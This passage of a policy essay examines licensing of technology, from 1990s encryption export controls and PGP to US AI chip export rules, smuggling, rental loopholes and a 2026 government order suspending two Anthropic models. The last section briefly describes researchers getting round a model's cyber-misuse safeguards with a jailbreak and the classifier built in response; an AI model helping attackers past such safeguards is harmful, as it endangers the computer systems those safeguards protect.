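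The next January, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The manufacturer put the cost at $584 per message, while Netscape had said at least $10,000 of computing time. The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
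|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

The committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Like the limits on computer speed, the 40-bit limit became weaker every year as hardware improved.

### PGP and the investigation of its author

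Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program, in June 1991. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he missed five mortgage payments while developing it. One friend posted it on Peacenet, an internet provider used by political activists around the world. Another posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, with the label "US only". The label was only advisory, though Zimmermann had believed it controlled where the posting went. By September 1992, volunteers in several countries had helped him produce a second version in about ten languages.

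US Customs then began to investigate. Zimmermann was easy to identify, but prosecutors would have had to show that he meant to export the program. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that he maintained throughout that he had not put it on the internet himself. He wrote only much later, in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world and had kept quiet because saying so would have helped the prosecutor.

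The government dropped the Zimmermann case on 11 January 1996 and gave no reasons. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, cautioned people against "concluding the Internet is now free for export" (circulated by McCullagh, 1996, in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*).

Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular. He is not a neutral witness, but the case did attract a lot of press coverage. He also recalls Robert Morris, a former NSA official, telling him that when PGP appeared, the agency was particularly worried that the published source code would show many other people how to write strong encryption.

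Even so, most people who could have downloaded PGP never encrypted an email. The committee pointed out that separate security programs were less convenient than encryption built into a browser or word processor, so people used them less.

### Source code in print

The State Department had allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained source code. Zimmermann saw that PGP's source code could be exported the same way, since it would be politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. MIT Press therefore published the code as a book that readers could scan back into a computer, as Zimmermann (1995) explained in *Author's preface to the book*. But the department refused to let the code from Schneier's textbook be exported on a disk, which led to one of three lawsuits over licensing the publication of code, brought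 by Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger.

In 1997 activists exported the code for a new version of PGP as printed books. They took 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. By August the code was on a website at the University of Oslo. IEEE's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* noted that it was unclear whether any court had approved the method. Volunteers did the same with another version, which they finished scanning in early 1999 (Inux, 1999).

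The scanning probably did little to make PGP easier to get. The Irish Times reported that a copy of the finished program was already on a Dutch server, presumably after an illegal export. But the activists gained a version that they could distribute openly and that cautious users could feel safe installing.

### Foreign products

Buyers abroad did not need American software to encrypt their data. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

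Brokat, a German firm that sold internet banking software, got its start by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software too.

The number of products is weak evidence of their quality or of how many people used them. Researchers working on an earlier version of the survey had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The National Research Council committee read some of the foreign brochures and found serious weaknesses in the products, including a British program that accepted a one-character key. The committee did not think American security products were better on average.

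In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count and found 865 products from 55 countries. That total includes 304 American products, which the 1999 count of 805 left out. The comparable figure for 2016 is 546, a fall from 1999. Neither survey was presented as complete, and few products appeared in both. Together they show that customers had many foreign alternatives in 1999 and still had them in 2016.

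### How the United States relaxed the rules

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. The stricter State Department rules still applied to encryption classed as a defence article (Grimmett 2001, *Encryption Export Controls*). For two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they worked on "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key.

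The government then dropped the key recovery condition. Companies could export 56-bit products to all but seven countries after one technical review, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. By then 56-bit encryption was no longer safe either. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to crack a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in under three days.

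The largest change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to private customers in most countries, generally after a technical review. Published source code needed no review, but its developer had to send the government a copy or the web address by the time of export. Email was enough, and the bureau estimated that each notice would take five minutes.

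The rule replaced the licence for published code with a duty to notify the government. It also allowed for developers not knowing who would download a public file. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea remained illegal, but posting code on the internet did not by itself count as knowingly sending it there.

Another rule in October 2000 removed a 30-day waiting period for some destinations. In March 2021 the export bureau, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), ended some remaining reporting duties. Developers no longer had to send a notice about published source code unless it used non-standard cryptography, such as a secret algorithm that no recognised standards body had approved (*Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*). The bureau expected the changes to cut email notices by 80 per cent, according to JD Supra.

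### France and China

France went further than the United States and controlled the use of encryption within its own borders. A 1990 law required prior authorisation to use encryption to keep messages secret. A 1996 law relaxed this for users who left their keys with an approved third party, from whom the authorities could obtain them. In 1998 the government also allowed people to use keys of up to 40 bits without authorisation, three years after Doligez had broken a 40-bit key on French computers.

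In January 1999 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, said that the 1996 law severely restricted the use of cryptography without enabling the authorities to fight crime effectively. That March the government raised the limit for unrestricted use to 128-bit keys. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, listed France among the countries that had abandoned systems for depositing keys. A 2004 law removed all restrictions on using encryption, although suppliers still had to declare some products and obtain permission for some exports.

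China's 1999 rules required approval to make or sell commercial encryption products and barred people from using unapproved ones. Foreign companies protested. In 2000, officials explained that the rules covered only products whose main function was encryption, so they did not cover ordinary mobile phones, browsers and operating systems.

China's Cryptography Law, which took effect in January 2020, separates encryption for state secrets, which remains under strict control, from commercial encryption. Importers need a licence for some commercial products that affect national security or the public interest, and the government's first list included encrypted telephones and specialised network equipment. The law exempts encryption in mass-market consumer products from both import licences and export controls. China restricted its citizens' communications in many other ways, so this exemption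 is good evidence that licensing such products was impractical or too damaging to trade.

### Did the licence fail?

The argument that licensing failed is that people could get strong encryption anyway. Anyone with an internet connection and some technical skill could get PGP, and companies could buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers. The committee reported that some foreign targets of American intelligence already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Major powers designed their own encryption, so restricting American products could not have stopped them.

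The case for the licence is that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and a government study in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Netscape offered a browser with 40-bit encryption for download and sold a 128-bit version in boxes. Most of its American users had the weaker version because it was easier to get, though they could legally use the stronger one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and many American customers would never replace it.

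On the evidence, the licence delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. Vermeer agrees that it very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but adds that motivated users, who may have worried the NSA most, could still get it. The size of the delay is much less certain. Few people used encryption even inside the United States, where they did not need a licence, and the committee thought a lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason. The main restrictions ended in 2000, but encrypted pages did not become a majority of those loaded in the Firefox browser until early 2017.

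The value of the delay depends on what the NSA learned from messages that stronger encryption would have hidden, which outsiders cannot measure. Any intelligence gained would have come mainly from people and organisations that relied on ordinary commercial software. The delay also left businesses and private users, including many Americans, with weaker protection.

### Weak keys in 2015

Some of the harm came long after the rules had changed. Software makers had built a weak "export-grade" option into the system that protects web connections, and many left it there so that old programs would still work.

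In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker on the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. If the website still offered this, it sent back a 512-bit key, and many browsers had a bug that made them accept it even though they had not requested it. By then an attacker could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many websites each used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

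University of Michigan scans found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable when the flaw became public, as were 9.6 per cent of the million most popular domains. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

Logjam, disclosed that May, used a similar trick against another way of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular domains. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit number. After about a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

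These percentages measure how many sites were exposed, and nobody knows how many were attacked. Software makers share the blame, since they had been free to remove the weak option for 15 years, but they would have had little reason to create it without the export limit. Vermeer also links the practice of weakening encryption for export to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard used by police and other emergency services.

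### How AI weights differ

People can copy AI weights and send them abroad as they did PGP, but a model is much harder to create than an encryption program. Zimmermann developed PGP with no funding, using algorithms from the open academic literature, and a competent programmer elsewhere could write a substitute. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, and no one can learn from the finished weights how to train another. A government that licensed the publication of such models would therefore have far fewer developers to watch. It would still depend on other governments, because one foreign developer could publish a comparable model.

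Weights are also much larger than PGP's source code. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Printed at two characters per byte and 4,000 characters per page, it would fill 500 million pages, compared with 6,000 for PGP, so nobody is likely to export one as a book. Size is less of an obstacle to digital copying. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the file in a little over two hours, and it would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

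The hardware needed to run the file is a more lasting difference. PGP worked on home computers of the early 1990s, including the Commodore Amiga. A trillion-weight model needs a terabyte of memory just to hold its weights, or 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A government that could not stop people from copying the file might still be able to restrict the sale or rental of those chips. Such restrictions would do little to limit the use of smaller models, which can run on a laptop.

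## Can governments license large-scale computing today?

Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that governments can regulate AI more easily through its hardware than through data or algorithms. Large data centres are easy to find and measure, and their owners can turn users away. The chips also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

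If this argument is right, a licence for large-scale computing should work better than the CB radio licence did. The United States has been testing the argument since 2022 by licensing chip exports and, since November 2026, some of the computing that foreign data centres rent out. So far the licences have affected companies that run data centres more quickly than dealers who resell chips.

### Licences for chips

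In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the same rule covered computers that contain such chips and some items for making semiconductors. The United States also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A company may therefore need American permission to ship a chip made in Taiwan from Malaysia to China.

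The original limit applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The main limit was a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast.

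Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent does. BIS issued guidance confirming this on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

The Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also covered some model weights, sorted countries into three tiers. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each would have had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the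 rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear for a time afterwards which older requirements still applied.

Direct sales to China then became easier in one respect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips below 21,000 TPP that also met a limit on memory speed, and began judging those applications case by case. The H200 qualifies because it has the same processing speed as the H100, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, does not. Applicants have to arrange independent testing in the United States and put safeguards on remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

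Few chips seem to have reached China this way. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November 2026. Chinese companies got far more of their restricted computing power by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Smuggled and rented chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

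### Smuggling

Chips are hard to spot in transit, although a working data centre is conspicuous. A server containing eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so one lorry can carry a hundred such servers.

Smuggling seems to have grown as the rules tightened. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* reports that in late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the volume was still fairly low. By 2025, according to Lee and Li's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, the Financial Times had found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia's high-end chips entered China through the black market in three months. Vendors advertised the chips on social media and offered after-sales service.

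Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but import and export records often disagree for innocent reasons.

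SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a much higher figure. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), it estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. It also found that China reported 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan did. This is partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of the servers may also be ordinary ones that need no licence, but shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, about the price of an AI server.

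Using public statistics, Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. That is too little to account for 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 chips, which would cost about $37 billion at $400,000 per eight-chip server. Trade in earlier years may explain some of the difference. SemiAnalysis believes that the largest source is re-exports from the United States, but this part of the estimate relies on private data. There is good evidence of smuggling worth several billion dollars. The 1.5-gigawatt figure could be right, but the public evidence does not establish it.

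*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal prosecutions since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald relays reports that a Bangkok firm in that case received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. That mismatch could have made an investigator suspicious before any chips were found.

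The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, is less clear. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even with the seller's help, the US government had trouble establishing where one customer's chips were.

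Under American law, smuggling can bring up to 20 years in prison and civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale. A dealer who sells servers worth V at a markup m gains mV and risks a fine of 2V. The fine deters a dealer who weighs only money if the probability p of being caught and made to pay is greater than m/2. With a markup of 50 per cent, the authorities would have to catch more than one sale in four and collect the full fine each time, which may be impossible if the seller is a shell company with no money left.

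One in four would be hard for BIS to achieve. According to Dennis, the smuggled chips are worth far more than the agency has to spend. The threat of prison matters more, but mainly to people American prosecutors can arrest or extradite.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to an article by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy chips barred from sale to China and rent them to Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies.

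In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but the proposal never took effect. It would have been closer to notification than licensing, since customers would not have needed permission, and it would not have covered a foreign company that bought its own chips.

The estimate that nearly half of China's AI compute came from smuggled or rented chips cannot show what share of companies broke the rules. Smuggling is illegal, but most of the rentals were lawful, so the estimate partly measures how much the rules did not cover.

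The legal difference between owning and renting also matters to a July 2026 accusation against the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models, as Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports. Moonshot needed a licence if it owned the servers, wherever they were, but only renting them from a company with no Chinese parent was generally lawful at the time.

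Moonshot came up again in November. According to Chinese financing filings, it was renting banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. It was also reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

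### The rule of 19 November 2026

That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country on an American list of arms-embargoed states. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States.

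A significant volume means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. Under American export law, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and deliberately ignoring the signs is no defence. Suppliers and data centres must therefore investigate who owns their customers. The cloud identity checks that failed in 2024 have in effect returned as part of complying with a licence requirement.

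The threshold covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Without this provision, an operator could put 500 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings and stay below the limit in both.

The requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre might buy its chips to serve a Malaysian bank and later offer them to a Chinese AI developer. American export rules treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator would need a licence before switching.

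Data centres that were serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to Nvidia's products could be worse than a fine for an operator that needs new chips every few years, but the threat is weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, which is understandable given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

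BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because it does not think they pose the same security threat. But chips used to recommend videos can later be used to train a language model, so whoever checks compliance will have to know what the customer is running.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the supplier must report monthly.

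This exemption makes enforcement easier, because American courts have jurisdiction over American parent companies. It also gives those companies an advantage over local rivals, which have to apply and wait. A Malaysian data centre company might reasonably compare it to the radio licences that protected established American stations from new competitors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to do this. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, though BIS must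 still review applications and find violations.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that reach it:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,300 | 2,260 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

A cluster of 760 H100s costs tens of millions of dollars, but it is small by the standards of leading AI companies. At full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, it performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it would need more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for a training run in President Biden's executive order. The order's threshold for a cluster was about 130 times the new limit.

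Computing just below the limit is still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100, so 760 of either chip could have done the work in roughly five months. V3 is now two years old, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. A fixed threshold will therefore allow more capable models each year. Fixed limits on computer speed went out of date in a similar way in the 1990s, as they covered more and more ordinary machines.

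BIS could lower the threshold to compensate. It would then have to examine smaller customers, including more universities and companies with no interest in leading models, and the same few officials would have more applications to read.

### The first weeks

The rule affected business before its deadline. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Reports cited by Nanos and colleagues say Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, banks suspended loans, and some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud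 business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

These are early reports, and a delayed deal may go ahead once the operator has a licence. Even so, the reaction was strikingly fast. BIS did not have to visit the data centres, because Nvidia, the server makers and the banks all had reasons to avoid trouble. Parliament used a similar method against the offshore radio stations when it made their British suppliers and advertisers liable. The method suits AI better, because an alternative to Nvidia is harder to find than another company willing to deliver fuel to a ship.

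The reaction also suggests that earlier rentals continued mainly because they were legal. An operator with a large building, a bank loan and a published address behaves more like a licensed broadcaster than a pirate one.

Renting computing power within the United States remains possible because the rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, not chips bought and used in America. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. American authorities could inspect such a site more easily than one in Indonesia, but the company would still get the computing power.

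### Splitting the work

A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Whether this helps depends on what the company wants to do with the chips.

The work of running a finished model is easy to split across data centres. Each user's request is mostly independent of the others, so ten data centres can each hold a copy of the model and answer a tenth of the requests. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese companies may train models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would let them use their best-connected chips for training.

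Training is harder to split because the chips have to keep combining their updates to the model. If a model has 10 billion weights and the update to each weight takes two bytes, each site would have to send about 20 gigabytes after every training step, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The step itself might take only a few seconds, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

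In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains separately for about 500 steps before exchanging results. In the example above, this would reduce the average delay to about a third of a second per step. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-weight model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. This shows that the chips used to train a model need not be in the same building. But the model was far smaller than a leading one, so the run does not show that a company could train a leading model across dozens of rented sites without losing much efficiency.

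BIS might argue that sites working together on one model were linked, even if they had different owners. But each operator would see only a customer renting fewer chips than the limit, and might have no reason to suspect nine others. To find the whole arrangement, BIS would need all ten operators to report their small customers, which the rule's threshold is meant to spare them from doing. The customer would have to negotiate ten contracts and keep all ten operators from asking questions. For now, splitting probably makes large training runs slower and more expensive for Chinese developers without preventing them.

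### Chinese chips

The United States can limit others' computing by withholding American chips only while those chips are better or more plentiful than the alternatives. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has tried to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips, so Huawei's has about 5.3 times as many chips and almost 1.8 times the total performance.

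The method needs more electricity and many more chips. A country with plenty of power may accept the extra electricity use, but it is still limited by how many chips its factories produce, and American controls on chip-making equipment make it harder for China to produce them. Chinese companies have been willing to rent Nvidia hardware through chains of unlikely intermediaries, which suggests that domestic chips did not yet meet their needs in 2026.

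Licensing can therefore still delay Chinese developers, and the delay may matter more than it did in the 1990s, when a foreign buyer could assemble a fast computer from a few dozen ordinary processors. Today ordinary processors are far too slow, and the fast ones come from a handful of firms. But every restriction gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei, just as being refused a Cray supercomputer gave India a reason to build its own. Nobody knows how much the controls will speed up China's development of competitive chips, so it is hard to say how much of the delay will last.

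### A person with one graphics card

None of these rules requires home computer owners to have a licence. Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy.

Export controls have covered a consumer product before. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in 2022, exceeded the 4,800 limit that BIS adopted in 2023. The controls then applied to exports of the card to China, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. But the duty was on sellers, and players who already owned the card did not have to do anything.

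The November threshold is much further away. If graphics cards double in speed every two years, a single card will take about 22 years to reach 12 million TPP. A government that wanted to license individuals would have to set a limit thousands of times lower, and would lose the features that make large-scale computing easy to regulate. Gamers, film editors and scientists own millions of such cards, many of them second-hand, and use them directly rather than through a data centre operator.

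A single graphics card can run a useful AI model, though it cannot train a leading one. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with 30 billion weights, which takes up 15 gigabytes when each weight is compressed to half a byte. The card draws at most about 450 watts, less than a hair dryer, so electricity use would not reveal that someone was running the model.

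## What happened when the United States required a licence for hosted AI models?

Every request to a hosted model goes to servers that its provider controls, so a government can enforce a licence requirement through the provider, without searching homes for graphics cards. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

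### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block requests that might help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of approved partners for defending computer systems.

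Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June. The company now needed an "individually-validated license" to transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

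The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that the researchers had obtained one working demonstration of an attack, and that every other model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

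Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government's evidence is hard to judge. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers there tested the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

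### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

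Commerce lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the company had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments therefore worked much like licence conditions, although Commerce had lifted the requirement instead of granting a licence.

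Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocked harmless requests from programmers more often too.

### "Is informed" letters

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned dealings with specific customers, but this one covered every foreign person in the world.

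Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. BIS can therefore impose a licence requirement with less consultation than it needs to decide an application. This faster process could help if a jailbreak really did give attackers a new weapon, since a published rule might come months too late.

But the company and its customers may not know what would satisfy the government. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

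Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule meant to keep items from military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second is poorly suited to a worldwide ban. Commerce could reply that a foreign agent can pose as a customer from anywhere, but that argument would justify restricting almost any online service an intelligence agency might find useful.

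### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Commerce's order also relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company may need a licence to export to India before it shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

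The rule fits Anthropic's employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Customers get only the model's answers. Reddie (2026) calls this "access to capability rather than possession of technology" in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

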